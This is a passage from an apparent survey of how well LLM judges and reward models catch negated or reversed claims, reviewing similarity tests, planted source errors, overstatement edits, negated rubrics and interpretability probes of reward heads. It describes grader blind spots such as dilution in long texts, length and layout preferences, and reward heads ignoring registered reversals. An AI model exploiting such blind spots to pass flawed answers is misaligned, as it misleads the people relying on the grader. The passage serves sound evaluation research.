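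In the closest 2026 test of an AI judge on negation, the negation is in the question rather than the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation? (2026)* examines whether language models change their answers when a question is negated. For example, a model that answers "Rome" when asked which city is not the capital of Italy has ignored the "not". An AI judge graded the answers on three criteria, using a separate call for each. One criterion was whether the model had merely repeated its answer to the question without the negation. The researchers report that the judge's verdicts closely tracked human judgment.

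This is encouraging because the judge has to understand the negation to grade the answer. But its instructions explained that the test was about negation and specified what to check. A judge with a general prompt would have to notice one missing "not" in a long answer without that help.

*Eval-Pair Matrix (2026)* describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which researchers planted false claims in the documents that models read before answering. Judges from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families flagged between 78% and 91% of the answers that had adopted a false claim, depending on which model judged and which one answered. Not all of the planted claims were reversals, so these figures don't measure how often judges miss reversals in particular.

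In 209 verdicts, a judge raised a false alarm, flagging an answer that had avoided the false claim. In 176 of these, the answer had either pointed out a conflict or declined to answer. An answer that points out a conflict may repeat the false claim to question it. Some judges may have reacted to the claim's presence without taking enough account of what the answer said about it, but the published counts don't separate these cases from refusals.

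There is very little evidence for languages other than English. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of original and damaged answers in four languages. The judge chose the original in 81.5% of decisions in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. None of the edits adds or removes a negation. Only two of the five types of edit, changing numbers and deleting names, clearly affect what an answer claims, and the paper doesn't report them separately. With ten original answers per language and one small judge, the test gives some reason to worry about Swahili but provides almost no evidence about reversals.

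### How much of the gap has closed

GPT-4-Turbo caught at most 73% of the negated facts in FBI when it compared two answers. In the test by Li and colleagues, every judge caught at least 97% of the logical reversals when the right answer came first. The higher scores may not mean that better models have nearly solved the problem.

But two of those judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, the same year as FBI. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, cheap model, and there is little reason to expect it to be a much better judge than GPT-4-Turbo. Since both did so well, much of the apparent improvement must come from differences between the tests. FBI allowed the judge to declare a tie and required it to choose correctly in both orders. The newer test forces a choice, and the 97% comes from a single order that favours the right answer. Most of its answers are also only three to five sentences long,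 so the judge has less text to search for an error.

The newer tests show signs of progress. On the 70 harder pairs with a reversal or a missing hedge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91%, compared with 79% for GPT-4o. Klein also had two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read some of the edits that both original judges had accepted. They rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, often because the new wording was weaker, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". The newer models may be noticing changes that the older judges missed, but they agreed with each other on only 73% of the edits they read, and no person checked which of them was right.

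There is enough evidence to say that recent judges usually catch a plain reversal when they see both versions of a short text, but not to say how often they catch one in a long answer that they grade on its own. Developers often use judges this way, and GPT-4-Turbo did worst in this setting. The newer results for single answers come from very small samples, a 7-billion-parameter judge or other kinds of edits. Newer judges still miss many planted errors in maths, as Hassell and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

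Doddapaneni and colleagues published their edited answers, so a developer could test a current judge on the same 91 negated facts and 516 harmless edits. None of these newer studies did so. A good result could overstate the judge's ability, because the answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them. New negations made in the same way would avoid that problem.

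## Tests that vary the kind, place and surroundings of the edit

The tests in the last section differ in several ways at once, including the length of the answers and whether the edit negates a fact or swaps cause and effect, so it is hard to tell why a judge did better on one test than on another. A few studies keep the task fixed and vary one property of the edit, such as its kind, its position or the text around it. Others leave the answer unchanged and vary the source, the question or the rubric.

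### One altered sentence in a longer text

Aksoy and colleagues ran the most systematic of these experiments. They took Wikipedia articles, altered one sentence near the middle, and had seven models rate the altered text's similarity to the original from 0 to 100. They prompted the models to rate shared meaning rather than wording.

A program made three kinds of edit. It inserted "not" (as in "Caesar was not a Roman general"), replaced a name, place or date with another from the same article, or swapped "and" and "or". It then put zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it, which allows 100 layouts. These surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. With seven models, three edits, two kinds of surrounding text and 100 layouts, there were 4,200 combinations, and the researchers ran at least 100 documents for each. Because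 they tested every combination (a factorial design), they could compare a negation with a name swap at the same place in texts of the same length. They used only articles that allowed all three edits.

Negation drew the largest penalty, followed by swapped names and then swapped conjunctions, whether the surrounding text was related or unrelated. This is the same order reported earlier, but the size of the difference varied widely between models. With related text, GPT-4o rated negated documents 37 points lower on average than documents with a swapped conjunction. The gap was 15 points for Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and only 5 or 6 points for the three GPT-5.6 models.

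Negated one-sentence documents got average similarity scores from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol). A high similarity score isn't in itself an error here, though 52 would be far too high as a quality grade for a false answer. A sentence and its negation have the same subject and nearly the same words, and the prompt's scoring guide gives credit for a shared topic.

A low score doesn't prove that a model understands the edit either. As Aksoy and colleagues point out, their negations always insert "not", so a model that treated any new "not" as a major change would produce the same results. A test could check for this by adding a negation that doesn't change the meaning, as in "It is not false that Caesar was a Roman general". A model that understands the sentence should lower the score only slightly.

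### Longer texts dilute the edit

Suppose that a document has k sentences, one of which is altered. If a model gave full credit for every unchanged sentence, no credit for the altered one, and equal weight to all of them, the score would be

100 · (k − 1) / k

This value is 0 for one sentence, 50 for two, 90 for ten and 94.7 for nineteen. Aksoy and colleagues used it as a reference line. A score above the line means the model either gave the altered sentence some credit or gave it less than its share of the weight. A score below the line means the model treated the edit as damaging more than one sentence's worth of meaning.

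All seven models gave higher scores to longer documents. With related text, the average scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash across the three kinds of edit stayed above the line at every length, while GPT-4o's fell below it at nearly every length. Sol rated 19-sentence documents with a negated middle sentence as almost identical to the originals. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negation, Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, compared with 16% for GPT-4o.

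Sol's ratings are reasonable measures of overall similarity, since at least 14 of the 15 sentences match, but they would be dangerous as a safety check. If a developer accepted any rewritten medical leaflet that Sol rated at least 90 for similarity to the original, nearly every 15-sentence leaflet with one negated sentence would pass. The share of content left unchanged would also be a poor measure of quality, because a 19-sentence answer about dogs and chocolate could keep 95% of its content and still give advice that kills the dog.

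The prompt also affects the scores. Removing the descriptions of the four scoring bands raised Gemma's average for negated documents from 81 to 91. Using a scale that reserves its top level for texts that mean exactly the same thing lowered the average to 64. Even on that scale, Gemma put 75% of the documents with a swapped conjunction in the top level. Neither prompt changed the ranking of the three edits, so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of any penalty.

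Aksoy and colleagues also tried replacing Gemma's overall rating with a calculated score. Gemma listed the facts in each document as short triples of subject, relation and object, and a program measured the overlap between the two lists. This made the results worse. Gemma often worded the same fact differently from one pass to the next, so two copies of the same document scored only 58 on average. An edited pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the edits made no difference.

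### The position of the edit

Five of the seven models gave nearly the same score whether the altered sentence came in the first or the second half of the document. GPT-4o penalised early edits by up to 5.3 points more than late ones, and Gemma by up to 6.0. Gemma's 6-point difference was for negations, and it shrank to 0.9 when the researchers removed the scoring bands, so it isn't a fixed trait of the model.

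In these comparisons the model has both versions and can compare them directly. Position could matter more when a grader has to find an error in a long text. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests this by planting errors at different points in long answers. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse on longer ones, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A Skywork reward model's performance varied less with length, but it did better on errors near the end.

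The researchers suggest that the reward model learned this from its training pairs, which begin with the same prompt and differ only later. A late error is also closer to the last token, which determines the score.

Other results differ on whether the start or the end matters more. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges accepted the answer less often when statements were inserted at the start of a chain of reasoning than when they were inserted at the end. Inserting false statements made almost all the judges stricter, but inserting more of them had no consistent further effect. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models that checked financial documents found errors most easily near the end, then near the beginning, and least easily in the middle.

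GPT-4o and the models reading financial documents performed worst on the middle of a long text. The tasks and models differ too much for the results to support any broader rule. A developer who wants to know whether a judge will catch a reversal should test the same reversal in several places in the text.

### Related and unrelated surroundings

When Aksoy and colleagues surrounded the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article, the average similarity score rose in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and edit. The largest rise was 9.7 points, for Gemma on negations. Both documents in a pair had the same unrelated text, so they still differed only in the altered sentence.

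The researchers consider two explanations of how context might affect the score, with opposite predictions. The first is that related text can contradict the edit. If an article describes O'Hare as a major airline hub, a sentence denying that it is busier than Midway conflicts with the surrounding text, and the model penalises the conflict as well as the change. Unrelated text would not create this conflict, so the score should rise. The second is that related text makes the edit look like a minor slip in an otherwise consistent account, so the score should fall when the surrounding text is unrelated.

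The scores rose, which counts against the second explanation. Aksoy and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence for the first. Unrelated text raised the scores of negated documents most, and a negation is the edit most likely to contradict the text around it. For two models, the unrelated text also raised the lowest scores most. For negated documents, the 10th percentile rose by 30 points for Gemma and 15 for Claude Sonnet 5, while scores at or above the 60th percentile rose by 5 points or less.

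But both patterns could have a simpler cause. A sentence about airports in an article about the film *Goodfellas* is out of place in both versions, so a model might give it less weight, which would shrink every penalty by the same proportion. If unrelated text halved all penalties, a document that had lost 20 points would gain 10, and one that had lost 4 would gain 2. Negated documents and low-scoring documents would then gain the most, even if contradiction played no part. The researchers acknowledge that the overall rise fits both explanations.

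A better test would keep the surrounding text on the same topic and vary only whether it is relevant to the altered claim. For the chocolate answer, one version could follow the false advice with the symptoms of poisoning and another with facts about how people make chocolate. If judges react to contradiction, they should penalise the first version more. They would then penalise a reversed answer least when all of its text agrees with the false claim.

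The models' lower scores with related text contrast with people's tendency, mentioned earlier, to overlook altered meanings in coherent text. The comparison is loose, though, because the people in those studies didn't have the original text beside the altered version.

### Edits that overstate a claim

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges change their verdict on a specific criterion when an edit makes a scientific claim go beyond its evidence. Similarity ratings don't reveal this. The results below use cut-offs at which each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits.

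The edits fall into two groups. Scope edits make a claim cover more situations, for example by changing "some" to "all". Strength edits make a claim firmer without changing which situations it covers, for example by deleting "may". The table gives each judge's invariance S and sensitivity R, along with its sensitivity to each group of edits.

| Judge | S | R, all edits | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
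| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

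The judges missed between 44% and 91% of the overstatements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict after 14.0% of strength edits and 9.4% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Most of these judges are small, cheap models, and the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

The results also varied widely by type of edit:

| Edit | Group | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
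| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 |
| Wider domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
| Wider population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Deleted condition | Strength | 0.379 |
| Added intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 0.235 |
| Removed hedge | Strength | 0.210 |
| Reordered clauses | Harmless | 0.084 |
| More formal register | Harmless | 0.053 |
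| Changed format | Harmless | 0.029 |

Judges missed removed hedges most often, and reward models have a similar weakness. A judge that catches nearly half of the changes from "some" to "all" catches only about one in five removals of "may", although a careful reader would object to both.

The average gap between scope and strength edits is 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. It is positive for all seven judges, though only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Scope edits usually lengthened a sentence slightly, strength edits usually shortened it, and the judges gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences. That preference should have partly offset the damage from scope edits and made the gap smaller.

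The two groups divide the edits only roughly, however. Judges caught deleted conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. The division into scope and strength accounts for 40% of the variation between edit types. The researchers afterwards tried separating changes to an explicit statement of scope from changes to words of certainty or degree, and this grouping accounts for 50%. Judges may notice some kinds of wording more readily than others, whichever group the edit belongs to.

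One of the models used to prepare the test showed a similar pattern. Given the original and edited sentences together, it marked 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits as broadening the claim. People hadn't labelled these pairs, so the figures aren't detection rates, but they suggest that such edits can be hard to detect even when both versions are shown.

According to the paper's abstract, scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a prompt demands accuracy. The researchers predicted this but hadn't run the experiment.

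None of these edits negates a claim, so an average sensitivity of 0.319 doesn't mean that judges miss two reversals in three. Changing "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise", for example, makes the claim more certain but doesn't reverse it. A judge may also have lowered its grade without crossing the cut-off, which the study counts as a miss. Judges would probably catch a larger share of plain negations, since the models in the similarity test penalised them consistently, but Chen and colleagues didn't test any.

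### Changing the source instead of the answer

Editing an answer directly may leave clumsy wording or a contradiction that reveals the edit. *Eval-Pair Matrix* avoids this by planting the error in the passages that a model reads before answering. The judge then checks the answer against the original passages. The answer itself is unedited, so it is as fluent and coherent as usual, but if it repeats the error, it contradicts the original passages.

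One question asks how the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in her league. The original passages report a 48% rise, while the altered passages, and any answer that follows them, give 35%. Other records contain real reversals, such as one in which a verdict for the defence in a trial over the drug Zantac becomes a verdict for the plaintiff.

The judges, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, flagged 84.6% of the answers that plainly adopted the false claim. When they flagged an error, they cited an altered passage as evidence at least 94% of the time, so they were usually reacting to the right part of the source. They flagged only 66.7% of the answers that included both the true and the false claim. If contradiction always made an error easier to notice, this second rate would be higher than the first. But there were only 45 of these answers, and some may have mentioned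 the false claim without endorsing it.

Most of the 209 apparent false alarms mentioned earlier probably weren't mistakes. A reviewer checked 25 and found that in 22 the judge had caught a different error. Two more came from wrong labels, and one was unclear. The sample was small and had only one reviewer, but it suggests that the judges were more precise than the automatic count implied.

The test provides little evidence about negation in particular. Only 15 of the 300 records involve a negation or a change of modality (such as "must" to "may"), another 23 reverse a relation, and the researchers don't report detection rates by type. Reversals may also be rare among the answers the judges had to catch, because the models writing the answers were more likely to resist a reversed relation than a simple substitution, either by giving the true fact from memory or by pointing out an inconsistency.

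#### References that conflict with what the judge knows

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the judge's source is true, so a judge could sometimes reach the right verdict from memory. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made the reference answer false. They told the judge to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference. They kept the same two answers to each question, one true and one false, and swapped which one served as the reference. A judge that follows the reference should reverse both verdicts.

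Many of the 13 judges often didn't grade by the reference answer they were given when it was false. With a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from judges rejecting false answers that matched the false reference. The loss almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief. This suggests that the judges could follow a reference but gave more weight to what they already believed.

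GPT-5 did much better, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. On the science questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version trained to think first lost 13.8. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on the same questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but reduced its losses when the false reference was plausible.

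Some of the random references are absurd, such as one that names someone who isn't a footballer as the best goalkeeper, and in practice a judge might be right to distrust them. The results still matter for reversals, because a reference may help less when it contradicts common belief, as a company's unusual refund policy might. References helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal in FBI, but there they usually agreed with what the model already knew.

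### Negation in the question

Adding "not" to a question can reverse which answer is right without changing either answer. For example, the right answer to "Which can a dog safely eat, plain chicken or chocolate?" is "plain chicken", but with "not safely eat" in the question, it is "chocolate". The answers don't show which version of the question was asked, so the grader has to use the negation in the question.

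For a reward model, the two questions and two answers also make it possible to cancel out irrelevant preferences. Let q be the original question, q′ the negated one, a "plain chicken" and b "chocolate". Then calculate

D = [R(q, a) − R(q, b)] + [R(q′, b) − R(q′, a)]

Suppose each reward is the sum of one amount that depends only on the question, one that depends only on the answer, and one for how well they fit together. The question's amount cancels within each bracket. The answer's amount cancels between the brackets, because each answer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A reward model that ignores the "not" gets D = 0, however much the word "chicken" raises its scores. A clearly positive D means the negation affected the score in the right direction.

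None of the studies described so far uses this design with a negation. The judge in the last section's study of negated questions was told what to look for, and the pairs in Contrast Instructions generally differ in topic or detail.

### Negation in the rubric

A rubric can contain a negation too, and rewording a criterion can test two abilities separately. A judge should change its verdict when the new wording reverses the criterion, but keep it when the new wording only turns a positive sentence into an equivalent negative one.

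*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reverses the criterion. In the results reported earlier, Gemma and LLaMA wrote the answers, and one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded them all. When it failed, it nearly always decided that both the original criterion and its reverse were unmet. It did this in 82.4% of cases for Gemma's answers and 64.7% for LLaMA's. It decided that both were met in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases, respectively.

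The judge therefore tended strongly to fail answers, whichever way the criterion pointed. Negative wording may have contributed, since the word "not" was more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet, but this is only a correlation, and such criteria may be harder to meet. Either way, the low flip rates don't measure only how well the judge understands a reversal.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, changed the wording of the judging criteria but kept their meaning the same. They phrased each of 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports someone in distress as both a positive and a negative requirement, in English and in Korean. Six low-cost models applied them to Korean conversations. A model gave different verdicts on the two versions in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. Since the versions mean the same thing, at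 least one verdict in each such pair must be wrong.

Some of these changes are random, because the models didn't always repeat their own verdicts on identical requests. But in one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly failed to apply the negation. The Korean criterion means that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The model marked it as violated and gave the counsellor's summary as the reason, so it had read the conversation correctly but applied the rule backwards. Double negatives like this can confuse people too.

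Stronger models did better. On short constructed conversations in Korean, Claude Opus 5.5 never changed its verdict between the positive and negative criteria when they were in English, and changed it in 3.5% of cases when they were in Korean. Its settings differed from those of the other models, and Claude had written all the test material without human review, so the comparison may be biased in its favor.

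The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can cause a related problem. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that reverses the numbering but keeps every definition, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, after the researchers converted the scores back, they matched the original scores no more closely than two ordinary runs matched each other. Every judge lost some agreement, though the amount varied.

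Han and Kim recommend writing criteria as positive requirements where possible, and their data support this. On the constructed conversations, chance-corrected agreement between models from different companies was 0.89 for positive criteria and 0.78 for negative ones when the criteria were in English, and 0.83 and 0.51 when they were in Korean. Adding one example that met each criterion and one that violated it raised agreement on the negative criteria to 0.85 in English but only 0.56 in Korean.

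## Evidence from inside the models: registering a negation and scoring it

A grader that scores the reversed chocolate answer as highly as the original could have failed in one of three ways. It may not register the negation, so its internal state is almost the same for both answers. It may register the negation but compute the score from other features, such as tone and layout. Or it may represent both claims correctly but lack the fact that chocolate poisons dogs, which is needed to determine which claim is true.

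The scores alone can't separate these causes. A judge's explanation sometimes helps, as when GPT-4-Turbo mentioned errors without lowering its scores, but researchers can get more direct evidence by measuring and altering a model's internal states.

### Language models register "not" but often respond too weakly

Two studies from 2026 do this for negation. Both tested models that were completing sentences or answering questions, and neither tested grading.

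Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". Call the positive prompt P₊ and the negated one P₋. Each has its own right ending, y₊ ("bird") and y₋ ("dog", for instance). A language model gives every possible next word a raw score called a logit, so its preference for the negated prompt's ending is

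D(P) = logit of y₋ − logit of y₊, given prompt P

The researchers then used two measures:

Accuracy on negated prompts: the share of pairs with D(P₋) > 0

Sensitivity: the share of pairs with D(P₋) > D(P₊)

This sensitivity is much easier to achieve than a judge's sensitivity R, because any shift towards the right ending counts, even one too small to change the output. Suppose "bird" leads "dog" by 6 points on the positive prompt and by 1 point on the negated one. The model passes the sensitivity test but still completes the sentence as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The table gives the results for six open models, in percent.

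| Model | Right on positive prompts | Right on negated prompts | Shifted in the right direction | Right on negated prompts with late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

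Every model shifted in the right direction on at least 95% of pairs, but none got more than 58% of the negated prompts right. Random guessing would get 50% on either measure.

The last column comes from an experiment on attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier words to the current one. From a chosen layer onward, the researchers stopped the prompt's last token from attending to anything except itself and an uninformative first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that late attention promotes words commonly associated with the named concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", even when the prompt negates that concept. The gains may be slightly too high because the table reports the best starting layer for each model. The models still got about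 a third of the negated prompts wrong, so this effect of late attention explains only part of the problem.

The model processes the negation correctly in earlier layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell with nearly perfect accuracy whether a "not" came before the negated word, using the internal state at that word. Around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, attention passes on something closer to the opposite concept, such as promoting the word "solid" for "not gas". Blocking attention around that layer sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts.

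The layer-4 result shows only that the model represents a "not" attached to the concept. A grader could do the same without computing whether the whole sentence is true.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested models on open questions instead of sentence endings. The researchers inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks and counted how often a model's answer changed. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3 27B. Two recent commercial models fell within that range, GPT-5.6 Luna at 48.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 60.3%. When an answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

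A lack of knowledge can't easily explain these failures, because the count includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the negation. Models also repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In some cases, a model may have treated the "not" as a mistake, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, although the researchers screened the questions for grammar and ambiguity.

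In Gemma 3 12B, the negation shifted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction across questions. The average cosine between the individual shifts and their mean was 0.853, where 1 means identical directions. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the shift helps cause the change in answer. It reduces attention to the words that lead to the original answer, such as "Spain", and activates neurons that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

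The same changes occurred when the model repeated its original answer, but they were weaker. In one attention head, the answer-bearing words normally received a little over a third of the attention. The negation cut their share to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it didn't. Doubling the neurons' response in the failed cases reduced the share in which the model gave its original answer from 100% to 58.6%. A model can also fail because the alternative it favours is the answer it should avoid. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" whenever a question about capitals contains "not" will be wrong when the question is about France.

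Zhou and colleagues found that models process negation mainly by constructing an opposite concept, while the later study emphasises suppressing the old answer and promoting a stock alternative. Both found that the models registered the negation but that stronger influences often outweighed it.

These findings may partly carry over to reward models. A reward model starts as a language model, so it probably inherits the early processing of "not". But it doesn't have to produce an alternative answer, and training on preferences may change what its later layers do. The studies therefore make it less likely that graders fail to register the word at all, but they don't show whether the word affects the score.

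### How a reward model can register a reversal and ignore it

A small example shows how the reward head could ignore a reversal that the rest of the network has registered. Suppose the final hidden state has only two numbers. The first measures how tidy the answer is, and the second is positive if its advice is true and negative if it is false. The original chocolate answer has h = (1.5, 1), the reversed one has h′ = (1.5, −1), and the reward head's weights are w = (2, 0). The rewards are

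r = 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3

r′ = 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−1) = 3

The states differ by h − h′ = (0, 2), which is at right angles to w, so the reward gap is zero. Yet the second number alone is enough to tell the answers apart every time. Changing w, as HARVE does, could make the score reflect this difference without retraining the rest of the network.

A slight tilt in w helps little. With w = (2, 0.05), the gap is only 0.1, so a slightly tidier layout in the reversed answer could outweigh it.

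In general, the reward gap is the length of w times the length of h − h′ times the cosine of the angle between them. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and in that many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size. A clear internal difference therefore needn't produce a large reward gap unless training has aligned w with it. The 1/64 figure isn't an estimate for real reversals, because directions in a trained network aren't random and preference data favour true answers to some extent.

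The example covers only the last step of the calculation. A middle layer might register the reversal at the edited word without passing it on to the last token. Some reward models also have no single w. ArmoRM, for instance, combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that measures how closely a concept's direction matches w. In a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, the cosines for six concepts ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Pushing the hidden state one unit along the agreement direction raised the reward by about 1 point. In ArmoRM, where w was the average of the model's 19 directions, no cosine exceeded 0.08.

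The six directions may capture more than their concepts. Confidence and hedging should point in roughly opposite directions, but both raised Skywork's reward, so the method probably picked up something they share. None of the six concepts is truth or negation, and the size of the cosine for a reversal is still unknown.

### Judges whose internal states beat their verdicts

The closest evidence that graders register differences that their verdicts don't reflect comes from *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026). Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels in 45.6% of cases, even when averaged over both answer orders. A probe (a simple classifier) using the judges' internal states agreed with the labels in 84.6% of cases.

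Much of this difference comes from length. The better answer in these pairs is usually shorter, and always choosing the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' internal states therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect, though less than the uncorrected score suggests. Similarly, in reward models, the rank correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for a middle layer than for the final score.

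Removing a bias did not make the judges use this information in their verdicts. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction for length from the judges' internal states, the preference for longer answers disappeared, but agreement with people stayed the same. If a reward model behaved the same way, removing its bias towards length or layout would not be enough to make it penalise reversals of meaning.

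The probe had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The researchers had predicted this, because a single answer can't be preferred for being longer or coming first. The test used only two sets of 80 human scores, but it is a reason for caution about expecting the probe to help with reversals, since an original and its reversed version are also nearly the same length.

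The evidence has two further gaps. The answers in an LLMBar pair differ in many ways, so the probe wasn't detecting reversals in particular. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, which doesn't mean the judge used it. Mukherjee and Sitaram could change verdicts by editing internal states, but they say this doesn't establish whether the judges relied on the information the probe found.

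### Which features drive reward scores

Studies of the features behind reward scores have mostly looked at style, topic and attitude. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on 25 overlapping samples from each of two sets of human preferences. They compared how well the models ranked a pair when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. They then used 84 automatic labels for properties such as length, emotion, politeness and compliance to look for features that predicted each result.

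On new pairs, the models favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They usually ranked a short or refusing answer higher only if that pair had been in their training data. In the dataset with answers from 21 language models, they also learned to favour the style of particular language models.

In one result that bears indirectly on reversals, the strength of people's preference predicted a reward model's success well on training pairs but poorly on new pairs. People would presumably strongly prefer one of the two chocolate answers, but this result suggests that a strong human preference doesn't by itself make a new pair easy for a reward model. Training on one of the datasets used the strength of preference directly, which may have exaggerated the effect, but the same pattern appeared in the other.

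None of the 84 labels records whether a claim has been negated. Together with information about users and models, the labels explained 52% of the variation in performance on new pairs in one dataset and 38% in the other, so negation could still account for some of the rest. The researchers also searched for features without choosing them in advance and found mainly length, tone, formatting and topic. But this search used the language model from before reward training, so its results don't show what the reward models represent.

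*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* comes closer to testing polarity, because "correctness" is one of the 15 qualities that GPT-4o changed in each answer. In one example about betting on dog fights, adding incorrect information to the preferred answer raised its reward. But GPT-4o could rewrite whole phrases and didn't have to reverse a claim, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a negation.

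The same paper shows that adding two words can change a reward. The researchers took 110 answers from a set of conversations about harmful requests and compared them with versions that contained the phrase "the hell", as in "What the hell do you mean?" A 1.4-billion-parameter model preferred the rude version 75% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did so 15% of the time, so it usually penalized the added phrase, as it should. However, this edit changes the answer's tone and leaves its meaning much the same.

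Training data also seem to determine which differences affect the score. Two of the models in the study had the same architecture, but only one was trained on examples of harmless and harmful answers. That model's preferences depended more on harmful content, while the other's depended more on manner and helpfulness.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* uses a sparse autoencoder to examine an older reward model with 7 billion parameters. The autoencoder breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can delete a feature and see how the reward changes. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while an exchange of thanks or an admission that the user was right raised it. Deleting the feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

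Some of these habits clearly come from the training data. One reader counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address and 199 in which only the preferred answer did.

Although "I don't know" contains a negation, the feature seems to respond to an admission of ignorance. The experiments don't compare "Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is not the capital of France". The search also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, so it could easily have missed features that matter when two answers have similar rewards, as an answer and its reversed version might.

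### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment would probe a reward model's hidden states on reversed pairs. As in tests of scores, "not" has to appear in true statements as well as false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) arranges this in a study of small language models by putting each fact in four forms:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | Dogs can eat plain chicken. | Dogs can eat chocolate. |
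| With "not" | Dogs cannot eat chocolate. | Dogs cannot eat plain chicken. |

Let AT, AF, NT and NF be the average hidden states for affirmative true, affirmative false, negated true and negated false statements. The difference between true and false is then

t_A = AT − AF, without "not"

t_N = NT − NF, with "not"

The sum t_A + t_N is a direction that tracks truth in sentences with or without "not". The difference t_A − t_N groups the two chicken sentences together and the two chocolate sentences together, as if the "not" were absent. A reward model whose w matched only this difference would reward the claim that dogs cannot eat chicken.

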